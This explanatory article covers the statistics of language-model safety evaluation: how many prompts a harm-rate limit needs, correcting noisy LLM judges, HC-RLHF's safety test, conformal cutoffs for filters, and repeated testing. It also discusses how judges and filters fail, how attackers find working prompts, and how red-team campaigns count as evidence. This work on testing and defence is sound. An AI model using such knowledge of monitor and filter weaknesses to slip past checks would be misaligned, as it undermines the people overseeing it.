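Public test sets are too small for limits like this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench. But Kaur argues against dismissing such tests, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

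Limits on how much safety a model may lose depend on comparing two models, which takes more data than checking one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

All these numbers assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families written from the same template. If each family has m prompts and their results have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth roughly

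n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 prompts are worth about 8,800, which would support a limit of 0.034% instead of 0.01%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Asking for several answers to each prompt makes the result for that prompt more reliable, but it doesn't replace testing new prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict from a single Llama 3.1 8B answer differed from the majority verdict of 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts.

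Evaluators also need to say what they counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Few developers can pay people to read 30,000 answers, so they use an automated judge. Let θ be the true harm rate, s the share of harmful answers the judge detects and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The relation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) then gives

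measured rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless answers. The measured rate of harm is then 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%. Most of the flagged answers are false alarms, because there are 99 harmless answers for each harmful one.

The correction solves this equation for θ:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, that is 0.85% divided by 85%, or 1%. The method comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. The developer estimates s and f from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because s − f is then close to zero.

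The corrected rate can be unstable even with a good judge if harm is rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f. With 500 harmless answers in the calibration set, their formula puts a margin of at least 2.2 percentage points around the corrected rate of 1%, almost entirely because the false-alarm rate isn't known exactly.

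The correction is impractical for a limit of 0.01%. This judge would flag 5.0085% of answers from a model exactly at the limit and 5% from a model that never gives a harmful answer. To tell the two models apart, the developer would need about 25 million human labels to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely enough.

It is better to have people check every answer the judge flags, which takes about 1,500 checks for 30,000 answers. If they find no real harm, the only remaining uncertainty is about harm the judge missed. If the judge detects 90% of harmful answers, the developer needs 3/(0.9p) trials for a limit of p, or about 33,000 for a limit of 0.01%.

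The 90% detection rate is the weak point, because experiments with the judge Jev suggest that detection can be far lower on the harmful answers that remain after training. At 10% detection, establishing the same limit would take 300,000 trials. Detection is also hard to measure, because it requires collecting harmful answers, which are rare.

### HC-RLHF and the option to return no model

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier until the estimated average cost is near the threshold, but includes no test of whether the finished model meets it. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds one. It follows the Seldonian framework, in which the user states a limit and a tolerable failure probability δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

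P(it returns a model whose expected cost exceeds d) ≤ δ

The method has three steps:

1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. It trains a candidate model under a tightened constraint, average cost + K · S ≤ d. Here S is the standard deviation of the costs, and K depends on δ and the sample sizes.
3. It runs the candidate on the safety set and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is at most d, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

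The bound in the third step comes from Student's t-test:

average cost + t · S/√m

where m is the number of safety prompts. For δ = 10% and m = 4,000, t is about 1.28, so the added margin is 0.02 · S. The guarantee follows directly. The method can return an unsafe model only if the bound falls below the true average, and a valid bound does that with a probability of at most δ.

If each training batch holds 128 responses, K is about 0.5, and the margin during training is roughly 25 times as large as in the final test. With a standard deviation of 5, the training target is an average 2.5 below the threshold, while passing the test requires an average only 0.1 below it. The larger training margin makes candidates likely to pass, which partly explains the experimental results.

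In the main check of the guarantee, the team ran the method 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with d = 0 and δ = 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. By the zero-failure rule, 30 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 9.5%, just under the 10% target. However, the runs reused resampled data, so they weren't fully independent. Since no candidate was unsafe, the experiment couldn't show whether the test rejects unsafe models.

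A second experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the thresholds of −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred HC-RLHF's answer for harmlessness 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times. These results fit the theory, but Safe RLHF might have done as well with a stricter threshold.

The guarantee is also limited because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. The test can show with high confidence that a cost score is below the threshold, but nobody has tied that threshold to people's judgements of what is safe.

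The t-test is a poor choice for yes-or-no costs. If ten answers are all harmless, the average and standard deviation are both 0, so the test's upper bound on the harm rate is also 0. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that a valid bound needs a positive margin even when the sample has no variation. For harm rates, the exact method provides that margin, which is about 3/n when all n answers are harmless.

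A model that passes a test with δ = 10% can have much less than a 90% chance of being safe, because δ only limits how often an unsafe model passes. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates, 99 of which are slightly over the limit. About ten of the unsafe models will pass. If the safe one passes too, about ten of the 11 approved models are unsafe.

### Setting a cutoff from calibration data

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and calibrate a filter around it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose the filter's cutoff so that the expected loss on the next case stays at or below a limit α.

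The method needs n labelled examples and a loss of at most B that never rises as the filter gets stricter. It picks the least strict cutoff for which

(total loss on the n examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B counts the next case as the worst possible. If all n + 1 cases were known, we could choose the least strict cutoff at which their average loss is at most α. If the cases come in random order, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that cutoff is also at most α. The real rule never picks a looser cutoff than this.

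In this example, the loss is 1 when a harmful answer gets past the filter and 0 otherwise. With 500 examples and a limit of 5%, the cutoff may let through at most 24 harmful answers. With a limit of 0.01%, the method needs at least 9,999 examples, and at that minimum no harmful answers may get through. With fewer examples, it must use the strictest setting.

That is a third of the 30,000 trials required earlier, because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so a particular calibration set can produce a cutoff that is too loose. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to finding polyps in medical images with a limit of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual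 splits must have exceeded the limit. A developer who releases one filter would probably prefer a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

The guarantee also fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. For example, a loss that is the sum of harm and over-refusal falls at first as the filter gets stricter, then rises as the filter blocks more harmless answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to cases where adding one more example hardly changes the chosen setting.

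*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to several filters in sequence, each with its own budget. The first filter whose score exceeds its cutoff determines what the system does, such as refuse to answer. Each later filter receives only the answers that earlier ones let through, so an error in the first cutoff affects the rest. The algorithm allows for this by calculating later cutoffs with slightly looser versions of the earlier ones.

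In their alignment experiment, Joshi and colleagues used 500 examples for calibration and 500 for testing. The first filter scored answers for violent crime, weapons and self-harm; the second for other crimes, defamation and privacy; and the third for the model's uncertainty. Averaged over ten random splits, all three risks stayed close to their budgets.

However, the risk that each budget capped was the unhelpfulness of the refusals that a filter caused, as scored by Safe RLHF's reward model. The method then set each cutoff as strictly as its budget allowed. This is a sensible way to limit refusals, but it doesn't limit how many harmful answers get through. To limit those, the loss has to count harmful answers that pass, as in the example with 500 answers.

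### When use differs from the test

All these guarantees assume that the harm score is right and that test cases and real cases come from the same distribution. A mismatch between test and real cases weakens any limit, as in the earlier bound for proxy datasets.

Attackers deliberately create a mismatch by looking for prompts that work. If one attack prompt in 10,000 works, random testing would give a harm rate of 0.01%, but someone who finds the working prompt can use it every time and share it.

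Even a seemingly harmless change can invalidate a cutoff. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated a system to answer questions with an error rate of at most 10%. Changing the instructions to ask for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate to 20.3%, and recalibrating on a few hundred new examples lowered it to 6.7%. A cutoff therefore needs a new test after an update to the model, the judge or the system prompt. A few hundred examples would be far too few for a harm limit of 0.01%.

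Some methods keep checking the limit as results come in. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested one on medical and maths questions arranged in deliberately difficult orders. The method never exceeded its limit in 16 settings, while standard conformal risk control exceeded it in four. But in nine of the 16, each method avoided errors only by declining every question. The paper's method also needs feedback on whether answers were right, which is harder to get for harm than for maths.

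Skilled attackers can provide evidence that a fixed list of prompts can't. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. By Kaur's reasoning, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. But if the campaign succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence of safety. Developers therefore have to try the campaign on models known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt builds on the last.

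### Repeated testing

A test with a 5% error rate gives an unsafe model a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tests 20 unsafe candidates independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each test is allowed a 0.25% error rate, which keeps the overall chance of an error below 5%. For a zero-failure test, going from one candidate to 20 doubles the number of trials per candidate from 3/p to 6/p, so a limit of 0.01% requires about 60,000 trials without a failure for each candidate.

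If the developer doesn't know how many updates will follow, it can allow the first test an error rate of 2.5% and halve the rate for each later test. The error rates then never add up to more than 5%. By the tenth update, confirming a limit of 0.01% takes about 99,000 trials without a failure.

Extending a test after it fails is a less obvious way of repeating it. A developer might plan 30,000 trials, see one harmful answer, and continue to 47,000 trials, where one harmful answer is allowed. Each stage looks valid by itself, but together they give a model whose rate of harmful answers is exactly at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The developer has to choose the stopping rule before testing or use a method designed for checking results as they come in.

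The Bonferroni correction also isn't enough if developers use the test results to change the model. After they retrain it on the prompts it failed, a clean result on the same prompts is weak evidence of how it will behave on others. HC-RLHF's guarantee has the same limit, since it covers one use of the safety set. A team that gets "No Solution Found", adjusts the training and tries again needs fresh prompts as well as a smaller error rate for the new test.

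After release, developers can draw fresh samples from real use. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 randomly chosen answers to harm-seeking requests each day. At a harm rate of 0.01%, they find about one harmful answer every ten days. If a new attack raises the rate to 0.1%, they find about one a day, and the chance of finding none in three days is 5%. Harm-seeking requests are rare, so the team needs a classifier to pick them out of ordinary traffic, and reviewers never see the requests it misses.

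Monitoring can't replace a test before release because it detects harm only after the harm has begun. With 100,000 harm-seeking requests a day, the attack would produce about 300 harmful answers in those three days.
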